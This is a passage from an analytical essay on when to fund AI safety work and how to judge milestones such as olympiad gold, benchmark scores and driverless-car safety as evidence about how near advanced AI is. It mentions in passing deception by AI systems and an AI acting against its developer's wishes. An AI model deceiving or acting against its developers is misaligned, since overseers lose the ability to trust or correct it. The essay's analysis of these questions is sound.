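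Ord also considered *serial depth*, meaning that some work has stages that people have to complete in order. Even a very large crew can't build the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If alignment research is like this, a large budget released after a signal won't make up for a late start. But Ord was less certain of this factor than of the others. The examples he knew from business suggested that people need to start a couple of years early at most, much less than the White House report's 15 years or more.

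His advice in 2014 was to spend the next decade mostly on building up the field, then focus more on specific risks in the decades after that. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract serious academics to the subject. He relied on a survey whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade is now over and 2040 is 14 years away, so his argument supports much less delay than it did then.

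Another argument for early work comes from not knowing the date. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's colleague, points out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that many people will have the chance to work on dangers that come late, but only people alive and working now can prepare for those that come early. He compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. His formula for the value of extra work on the early case, relative to the later one, multiplies three ratios:

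relative value = relative probability × relative usefulness of today's work × (total work on the later case / total work on the early case).

The last ratio comes from assuming that, for problems of unknown difficulty, each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher is worth about 100 times more in the smaller field.

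Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. The median answers were that early arrival of advanced AI was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work done today was 1.5 times as useful for the early case, and that the late case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one.

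He also tried a second model in which work attracts more work, so an early boost to the field keeps growing. In that model, preparing for late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as preparing for early arrival. These estimates came from only five to eight people and varied widely. In the first model, combining all the lowest answers gives a ratio of about 0.1, and combining all the highest gives about 150. The calculation shows that the low probability of early arrival is a poor reason to ignore early scenarios, though it doesn't prove that they deserve more money.

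Later modelling by the Center on Long-Term Risk concluded that funders should probably be spending more now. Funders that wait also need to be sure their money will still be there when the signal comes. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, which reported the modelling, named the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt in November 2022.

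The forum post *Response to Oren Etzioni* compares waiting for canaries to refusing to fund the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until a local epidemic begins. By then the agency would need laboratories and trained staff that nobody had paid for. This is a good argument against putting off all preparation, but pandemics also show why some work has to wait. Nobody can finish a vaccine against a virus that hasn't appeared yet, although they can build the factory to produce it in advance.

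Work on AI divides in roughly the same way. Detailed rules for a particular kind of system can often wait until the system exists, since rules written years earlier may not fit it. But a government can't put off recruiting the people who will test the system, because they take years to find and train. Research that proceeds in stages should start early too, at least on the stages that don't depend on knowing what advanced AI will look like.

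Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, turn this into a policy for governments. They recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now, but build the expertise, secure testing and legal authority they would need to regulate competently later. They argue that these take years to set up, so a government that begins only when the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They oppose strict rules for now because such rules are hard to change once adopted, and cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

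The essay is much less convincing about cost. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend an almost unlimited amount on keeping their options open. They say that even a 5% chance of some positive impact would justify the cost of a measure "a thousand times over", but that requires a successful measure to be worth 20,000 times what it costs. A measure that prevented a catastrophe might well be worth that much, but most new offices and reports will be worth far less, and the cost-loss rule still applies to each of them.

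### Resilience without planning for superintelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, would also spend money before any signal appears, though they doubt superintelligence is the right thing to plan for. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology that spreads gradually through society and that people can keep under control. They think a system would have to perform well in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail at that stage. They regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

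They also reject calculations that start from the probability of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters have no past cases or precise model to work from, so they rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

That is a serious objection to any precise budget. It matters less for decisions about cheap defences, because the cost-loss rule depends only on whether the probability is above a threshold. If the threshold is 4%, people who believe the risk is 5% and people who believe it's 50% should make the same choice. People who think it's 0.1% should choose differently, and no formula will settle that disagreement.

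Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so as to limit the damage when it does. They list many "no regret" policies that they expect to help whatever happens with AI:

- protecting democratic institutions, including a free press
- paying for more research on AI risks and hiring more technical experts into government
- building early warning systems and defences against risks that people have already identified
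- requiring companies to report harmful incidents, and protecting whistleblowers.

Most of this work can't easily wait, and much of it would also help against advanced AI. They argue, for instance, that better computer security and stronger infrastructure protect against both human attackers and an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. People who fear superintelligence could support nearly all of the list, and would add alignment research aimed at much more capable systems. Someone who considers such systems far-fetched has less reason to fund that research.

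The sharper disagreement is over restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences or bans on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. They think such policies would be nearly impossible to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They would cautiously promote competition and open releases instead. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and want policymakers to be ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as the two of them expect.

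Option value is an argument against part of this advice. A government can't recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it, so readiness to change course is worth less after each release. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a few companies with a monopoly on powerful AI would also be hard to dislodge. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing between them requires judging which mistake would last longer, as in Pindyck's example.

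*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) discusses the downsides of such intervention. Stephen Downes, who doesn't really agree with the essay, summarises its objections: extraordinary interventions tend to restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. These are objections to coercion, so they hardly apply to a research grant.

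AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people could control it safely without solving alignment. If AI Futures is right about the speed of adoption, policymakers who planned to change course might have very little time to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the speed of adoption a key metric to track, but someone would have to choose a threshold and a response before it could serve as a tripwire.

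### Triggers for floods and asteroids

London's flood defences show how waiting for a signal can work. The Environment Agency published the first Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. According to its 10-year monitoring review (2021), the plan sets out several possible "pathways" for managing floods and a framework for switching between them as climate projections change. The plan benefits 1.42 million people and covers £321 billion of residential property, by the agency's figures in *Taking an adaptive approach*.

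The planners follow ten indicators. These include the sea level, the flow of the river and the condition of the defences, as a presentation by the Environment Agency (2021) shows, but also public attitudes to flood risk. Some of the thresholds are very exact. A fact sheet from the London Climate Change Partnership (2021) gives these:

- The barrier closes an average of 50 times a year.
- The water level that has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year exceeds 6.5 metres at the barrier. This is the threshold for a future barrier.
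- The same one-in-1,000 water level exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary.

Both heights are in metres above the standard British reference level. The limit on closures gives engineers time to maintain the gates, as the Environment Agency explains in *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Higher walls upstream would let the barrier stay open for more tides.

The planners have to finish building before the water reaches these levels, so they estimate when each threshold will arrive and count backwards to decide when to start. The agency intends to choose among seven long-term options by 2040 and have the chosen one in place by 2070. Thirty years seems a reasonable allowance, since London waited 31 years for the present barrier after the flood of 1953, according to *Before the flood*, a press article reposted on e-mc2.gr.

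Waiting until 2040 is therefore a deliberate use of option value. The University of Southampton reported in *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) that the water level in the estuary could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 in a high climate scenario, and the right design depends partly on how much it rises. Meanwhile, the agency is doing the work that can't wait, which until 2035 includes maintaining the existing defences and safeguarding land for later ones. If developers built on that land, some of the options might disappear long before the agency had to choose.

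It is also trying to reduce false alarms. Better tidal forecasts should mean fewer precautionary closures, which count towards the barrier's allowance of 50.

Even with all this measurement, the agency brought forward the deadline for improving the upstream defences by 15 years, to 2050, and the decision about the barrier by ten years, to 2040, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the target of 2070 for replacing the barrier didn't change, because the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had anticipated. If the agency had monitored only the sea level, it could have missed the need to act sooner. The agency is still monitoring, and in August 2026 it added a summary of a 15-year review to its page on the plan.

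Asteroids are even easier to predict than tides. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected only the limits of the measurements. More measurements then showed that it will not hit Earth in 2032.

At a 2% chance of impact, the cost-loss rule justifies any measure that costs less than a fiftieth of the loss it prevents. Extra telescope time easily qualifies, but evacuating a region seven years early would not. It made sense to wait before doing anything more expensive than telescope time, because the next observations would be informative and astronomers already knew, almost to the day, how long they had before the possible impact.

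For floods and asteroids, physics largely explains how the signal relates to the disaster. Engineers know how a higher tide causes a flood, and they can calculate what height of wall will stop it. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path years ahead from the laws of motion. For AI, no comparable theory connects the number of driverless cars, or the length of the tasks a model can complete, to the date of a catastrophe. Researchers can measure some of these indicators quite precisely and still not know how many years are left.

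AI progress might also speed itself up, whereas the sea doesn't rise faster for having passed a gauge at Southend. Winter and Bullock describe how AI systems that help write their successors could accelerate progress, in which case the years after a signal might bring much more change than the years before it. Someone who estimated the lead time from the earlier pace would then start building defences too late.

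## What makes a milestone good evidence?

With no theory to say how soon advanced AI will follow a milestone, people have to judge the milestone's likelihood ratio for themselves. Bayes' rule shows how far it should move their estimate:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a funder gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, so the odds are 1 to 9. She thinks a particular milestone has an 80% chance of happening within three years if advanced AI is less than ten years away, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so if the milestone happens within the three years, the odds become 2 to 9 and her estimate rises to about 18%.

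If the milestone had only a 10% chance of happening when advanced AI is far off, the ratio would be 8 and her estimate would rise to about 47%. A milestone is therefore good evidence if it would rarely happen when advanced AI is far off, regardless of how impressive it looks.

### What does a missing milestone show?

People who propose waiting for a milestone rely mostly on the fact that it hasn't happened yet. To find out how reassuring that is, the funder compares the milestone's chance of missing its deadline if advanced AI is near with its chance if advanced AI is far. For the 80%/40% milestone, those chances are 20% and 60%, so a miss lowers her estimate that advanced AI is near from 10% to about 3.6%. A miss on the 80%/10% milestone would instead lower it to about 2.4%.

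A miss is reassuring here only because she expected the milestone to come early if advanced AI was near. Suppose she instead thinks that computers may well master office work and science first, and gives the milestone a 50% chance if advanced AI is near and 40% if it's far. A miss then lowers her estimate only to 8.5%. So anyone who treats the lack of widespread self-driving cars as strong evidence that advanced AI is far off must think the cars would very probably be here already if advanced AI were near.

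Her two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, also have to average out to her starting estimate of 10%. The 80%/40% milestone has a 44% chance of happening overall, and 44% of 18.2% plus 56% of 3.6% is 10%. If she plans to raise her estimate when the milestone happens, she has to lower it at least slightly when the deadline passes without it.

### How informative is a rare event?

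The likelihood ratio leaves out how probable the milestone is in the first place. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, therefore score intermediate questions by their *value of information*, which is how much uncertainty the answer removes on average. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question by its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 bit when the probability *p* is 50% and zero when the answer is certain. If the milestone has an overall probability *q*, and the estimate becomes *p*₁ when it happens and *p*₀ when it doesn't, then

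value of information = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀).

At 10%, the funder starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The last column of the table shows the average share of that uncertainty each milestone removes.

| Chance if near | Chance if far | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% | 2.4% | 35% |
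| 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% | 3.6% | 9% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% | 8.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.5% |

The event in the bottom row would be almost conclusive evidence, but it has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. This makes it slightly less useful to wait for than the weak milestone above it. A funder can easily make the mistake of waiting for a spectacular sign, even though the more spectacular the sign is, the less she learns if it doesn't appear.

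### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

People rarely state these numbers before a milestone arrives. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, did so in his 2022 LessWrong post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

Christiano also gave transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on an enormous scale, a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, and expected a gold medal to raise this to perhaps 40%. That moves the odds from 1 to 3 up to 2 to 3, a likelihood ratio of 2. Together with his 8% forecast for the medal, this implies that he thought gold was about 13% likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about 6% likely if it wasn't. No medal by 2025 would have lowered his 25% only to about 24%.

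An AI reached the gold standard in 2025, and according to a comment on the post, Christiano confirmed the result. The result was also evidence about the forecasters. Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely as Christiano had, so by the same rule it doubled the odds that his judgment was better. But a commenter thought that one question, which neither man had spent much time on, should change anyone's trust in them by only about 5%, and Christiano largely agreed.

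### Counting the same news twice

Suppose a language model passes an exam for lawyers, and the funder gives this a likelihood ratio of 2. The model then passes an exam for doctors, which by itself would also have had a ratio of 2. If she multiplies the ratios to get 4, her estimate rises from 10% to 31%.

But both results may come from one improvement in how the company trains its models. Once a model has passed the law exam, the funder might expect it to pass the medical exam 95% of the time if advanced AI is near and 90% of the time if it's far. The medical result then has a ratio of only 1.06, and the two exams together raise her estimate to 19%. The correct rule is

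ratio for both = ratio for the law exam × ratio for the medical exam, *given that the model passed the law exam*.

The error grows quickly with the number of exams. If she treats five such exams as independent, her estimate rises to 78%, but if each exam after the first has a ratio of 1.06, it rises to only 22%. Missed milestones can also share a cause. If five household robots all miss their deadlines because nobody can build a cheap and reliable hand, the funder has learned about one hardware problem and perhaps very little about AI.

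The breadth of a single system's success is still evidence. If advanced AI is far off, one model passing five different exams without special preparation for any of them is more surprising than five programs each passing one. The funder should treat the five passes as one observation with its own likelihood ratio.

### Why the first successes mislead

Experts have to guess how much general ability a task needs, and some of their guesses will be much too high. The tasks they overestimate most tend to be the ones AI can do first. Suppose experts estimate that five tasks each need 100 units of general ability, but the tasks really need 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160. When AI reaches 40, it will be able to do the first task, and anyone who trusts the original estimate will conclude that AI has reached 100.

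Insurers face a related problem called *adverse selection*, in which the people keenest to buy cover are often the worst risks. Yudkowsky applies the term to AI's accomplishments. He argues that if a computer did something impressive-sounding in 1974, it was because the task turned out to have an easy solution rather than because the AI of 1974 was so good.

This makes it risky to choose the milestone after the event. Suppose ten tasks all seem to need human-level intelligence, but each has an independent 10% chance of having an easy shortcut that somebody finds. Even if advanced AI is far off, there's a 65% chance that somebody finds a shortcut for at least one of them. The news that "AI has done something we thought only humans could do" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 at most, and would raise the funder's probability from 10% to less than 15%. If she had named one of the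 tasks beforehand, the same success could have had a ratio of 8.

Yudkowsky's own examples are two board games. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Some people had expected such a win to require progress towards general intelligence, but Deep Blue's methods were hard to use for anything else. Yudkowsky thinks people learned a little about progress in AI, but mostly that computers could play chess without general techniques.

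He drew a different conclusion from AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo used relatively general methods, so he took its success as a sign that existing techniques would get closer to generality than he had expected. The two wins could have had almost the same headline, but AlphaGo's was much stronger evidence because of how the program won.

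Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know what AlphaGo implied about when advanced AI will arrive. He says we would need to see a thousand Earths go through the same events to find out whether advanced AI tends to follow within ten years of a computer Go champion. Sceptics can also reply that Go turned out to be easier than people thought. They may be right, but if they say this after every success without having said beforehand what would persuade them, no milestone could ever count as evidence.

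The olympiad bet had a similar weakness. A commenter who had won a silver medal at the olympiad pointed out that specialised software could solve some kinds of problem mechanically, especially in geometry. He thought such a program might have scored 35 of the 42 points in 2015 while being nowhere near able to solve the hardest problem. Christiano added that the AI had four annual chances, so it needed only one easy year. He had said he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems.

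Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the company's model worked without tools or internet access and that its success did not come from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". If so, the result is closer to AlphaGo than to Deep Blue. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing it that way. A milestone is better evidence if somebody outside the company can check how the system achieved it.

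### When the answers leak

A measure also becomes less informative when people aim to score well on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A school that wants better exam results can teach only what is in the exam. AI companies have a similar incentive because they advertise new models with scores on the same few benchmarks. A model may also score well because its training data happened to include the answers.

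SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source software. For each problem, a model has to change the software so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after three engineers checked each candidate problem, and it became a standard measure of how well models write code. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the benchmark.

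OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. In one, the tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

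These faults affected about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might score only about 84%. Scores levelled off near 80% because the models were running out of problems they could solve, but an observer could have concluded that AI progress was slowing.

The audit also found an error in the opposite direction. OpenAI tested three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning referred to a setting that wasn't in the instructions but had appeared in the software's later release notes.

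Answers can leak without any cheating, since the problems came from public code that many companies use for training. Whatever its cause, a leak can make a milestone much weaker evidence. Suppose a score of 95% would have an 80% chance if advanced AI were near and a 10% chance if it were far. If there were also a 50% chance that leaked answers would produce that score by themselves, those chances would rise to 90% and 55%, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 8 to 1.6. The score would then raise the funder's estimate that advanced AI is near from 10% to 15%, instead of to 47%.

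OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the replacement benchmark after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks were broken too. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten percentage points of that final score came from broken ones. Some of the tests were too lax, so a model could pass with an incomplete fix.

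Bad tests alone can't easily explain a rise of 57 points, so the models probably did improve. But whether a tripwire set at exactly 80% went off would have depended on faults that nobody had found when the benchmark came out. The olympiad has an advantage because its organisers write new problems every year, so a model trained before they were written can't have seen them. Companies can still train models for that style of problem, though.

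### Mapping which milestones matter

Cremer and Whittlestone wanted a more systematic way to choose canaries than asking someone to name an impressive task. They first presented their three-step method at a workshop, in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), and published a fuller version in 2021.

The organisers start by asking experts what stands between present AI and the event that concerns them. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and asking psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly for the milestones on the way to human-level AI, since that is outside those researchers' expertise. The organisers can then survey a wider group of experts to check whether they agree.

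The experts then draw a causal map. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. They can draw separate maps and then merge them in a discussion, or draw one map as a group and vote on disagreements.

Finally, they choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, which would unlock many others, and the bottlenecks, which block the way to something important. For example, suppose political campaigners say their automated accounts fail because voters soon notice they're talking to a machine. If language experts then find that several improvements all depend on recognising a person's mood from text, progress on that skill would be a warning sign of voter manipulation.

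The two kinds of canary provide different evidence. If a milestone is a true bottleneck, advanced AI can't arrive without it, so until it is reached, advanced AI is at least as far away as the remaining steps would take. But its arrival may mean little if plenty of other work remains. The arrival of a milestone with many outgoing arrows suggests that progress will speed up, but its absence isn't reassuring if AI could reach the same point another way. The map also helps avoid double counting, because it shows which milestones share a cause.

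To try the method on human-level AI, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews in which 25 experts from several disciplines had named the main limits of machine learning. They drew the causal map themselves, without the experts, and called it "far from definitive". It produced three candidates:

- representations that separate the parts of a situation and let a system treat them as interchangeable variables, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation
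- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise old conclusions when new information arrives
- the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as number or another person's intentions.

These are reasonable guesses about what matters, but none is yet an observable milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone don't give a test that would show when an AI has flexible memory, or an estimate of how long afterwards human-level AI would arrive. For example, if mathematical reasoning really depends on the first ability in the list, a model that reaches olympiad gold should already have it. AI would then have acquired that ability some time before July 2025, but people watching the map couldn't have said when.

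Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that experts might discover new connections, which would change the list of canaries, and that a wrong map could direct attention and money to the wrong area. They suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary because they would accept some false alarms to avoid missing an important change. The method also assumes a delay between the canary and what follows, though they admit that progress could be very rapid in some cases.

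They also warn that the exercise might speed up the progress it is meant to monitor, because anyone trying to build human-level AI could use a good list of the obstacles as a research agenda. They think the public benefit outweighs this risk, but a group that found an especially convincing bottleneck would have good reason to think carefully before publishing it.

### Has anyone tested the method?

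Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that people could judge their method's accuracy only by using it and checking its predictions. Nobody seems to have done this for their three candidates. The closest work is by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), who studied a similar method in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters* (people with excellent forecasting records) about which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds.

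The interviews helped produce more informative questions. Of thirteen new questions compared with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, nine were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

Even so, the best question scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible value of information, and the third best 1.7%. A computer passing a version of the Turing test, in which it has to pass for human in conversation, scored 0.27%. These scores come from only eight people, who were estimating how much they expected to change their minds. Nobody will know whether they do until the first questions are settled in 2030, and even that won't show whether they were right to change them. They were also judging evidence about extinction, so a milestone with a low score might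 still be strong evidence about when advanced AI will arrive.

People who disagree about AI also disagree about which evidence would be informative. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that forecasters worried about AI cared most about questions on alignment research, while sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful AI. The strength of a milestone as evidence, or its likelihood ratio, depends on what someone already believes about how AI works, so a milestone that convinces one group may not change the other's mind. A government that needs both groups' support would have to choose a milestone that both accept in advance, even if it is neither group's first choice.

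AI systems don't yet seem to offer an easy solution to the problem. Dai and colleagues asked eight language models to propose intermediate questions for 293 bets on a prediction market, and measured how much the market price moved when each answer became known. The three best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. Those questions were settled within about a month, so the researchers got quick feedback that nobody has for advanced AI.

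### Four tests for a milestone

Someone who proposes waiting for a milestone should be able to answer four questions about it.

- Can people who disagree about AI agree on whether it has happened? "Will the economy show signs of weakness?" fails this test, and so does "flexible memory". Some milestones are precise but private. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggested watching for AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive, which a company could observe long before anyone outside it.
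- Could AI reach it cheaply while advanced AI is still far off? The estimate should include specialised programs, leaked answers and unusually easy versions of the task.
- Would it come early enough? The most informative event in the study by McCaslin and colleagues was one in which AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual. That would be powerful evidence, but a defence against the same disaster would already be too late.
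- What will somebody do when it happens? The olympiad medal was supposed to raise Christiano's estimate from 25% to 40%, which would change the plans only of a funder whose threshold for acting lies between the two.

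## What did self-driving cars and other early milestones show?

Oren Etzioni published his list of canaries in 2020, so enough time has passed to see what became of them. He named four:

- AI that can formulate its own learning problems
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- AI doctors
- limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

In an interview that October, Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he also called them "trip wires", although he gave most of them no exact threshold. He said that if they went off, AI was a lot closer than he and other sceptics thought; otherwise, the danger remained hypothetical and decades or even centuries away.

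### Why Etzioni chose these four

Etzioni considered "machine learning" a misnomer. People choose the problem, collect and label the data and decide what counts as success, and the machine only finds statistical patterns at the end. He compared the machine to a penguin chick, which eats fish its parents have caught and chewed. A teenager who wants to drive, by contrast, signs up for lessons, notices that her parking is bad and practises it at weekends. An AI that could set itself a problem in this way would have a fundamentally new ability. John Etchemendy, the co-director of the Stanford institute who interviewed him, thought this was the best of the four canaries.

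Etzioni included driving on his list because it requires life-or-death decisions in real time, in the physical world and among unpredictable people. His example of a situation that a car might fail to handle was a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. He wanted companies to deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduced accidents, but said the canary would fall only with "human-level driving".

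In Etzioni's view, AI could already analyse medical images with superhuman accuracy, but this was a narrow slice of a doctor's job. An AI doctor would also have to interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. He also found it hard to believe that AI was about to take over the world when it couldn't work out what a pronoun referred to. He had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do, but Alexa had no answer.

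Etzioni rejected the Turing test as a warning sign because he thought human-level AI would already have arrived by the time a computer passed the full test. Etchemendy disagreed that passing would show this, because the programs that had done well were built to fool people, for example by changing the subject. Etzioni accepted that the test as people usually run it measures human gullibility, and said he would begin a proper one with the SAT, the American university entrance exam.

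He also rejected games as indicators, because people do most of the work of framing the problem and designing the solution. He called AlphaGo's win at Go a human victory. Yudkowsky had looked at how AlphaGo won and taken it as a sign that AI methods were becoming more general, so people who follow the advice to look at the method can still disagree about what a win shows.

### How safe are driverless taxis?

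Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. It operates in 15 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Its weekly paid rides grew from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, as Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

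The company has given less precise figures since then. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, notes that Alphabet gave no weekly figure in its July and October earnings calls, and that a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" in November. California's regulator publishes more detail. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million rides in the state in September, up 50% from a year earlier. But July and August were weak, and the quarter's total was 3% below the previous quarter's.

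Waymo's main rival in scale is the Chinese company Baidu, which said that its Apollo Go service gave more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Tesla is far behind Waymo in the United States, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's driverless Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin.

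The best safety data come from Waymo too. In September 2026, Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas with human driving over the same distance. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, regardless of fault. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. They also had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

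Waymo has an interest in these figures, but other evidence supports them. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Another study, of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Some of that gap could have come from comparing new cars with old ones, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with recent models that had modern driver assistance.

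Raw crash counts are much less useful. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded by 19 November. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing Waymo's share of the miles driven. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025. It also noted that the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023, and that fewer than 1% of this year's crashes in the county caused a suspected serious injury.

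Comparing collision rates can also mislead when they count different things. Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles to California's regulator for the third quarter of 2026, while American drivers have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). But the regulator counts any contact, however slight, and drivers don't always report minor collisions to the police.

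### What the safety figures leave out

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. An earlier edition of Waymo's safety page says its human benchmarks are for surface streets, which excludes freeways. The figures therefore support a claim about one company's cars on certain streets. We can infer little from them about companies that don't publish their mileage, a limitation that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes across this line of research.

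Other systems may be far worse than Waymo's. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). It had six of the 14 abilities they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests may have been harder than ordinary driving, but they show that Waymo's success didn't automatically give other developers a safe driverless car.

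Deaths are a harder problem for the statistics. American roads have had about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.25, human drivers would be expected to have 3.4 deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. If each death is a separate event, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a

e^(−3.4) ≈ 3%

chance of no deaths at all, and about a 15% chance of no more than one. Waymo has therefore only just driven far enough for even a perfect record to be convincing. And the national rate includes country roads and motorways, so it isn't quite the right comparison.

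The cars also still get help from people. Waymo's remote staff assisted them 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. A human driver who asked for help that often might be very safe, but few people would say she could drive as well as other people.

### Roadworks and school buses

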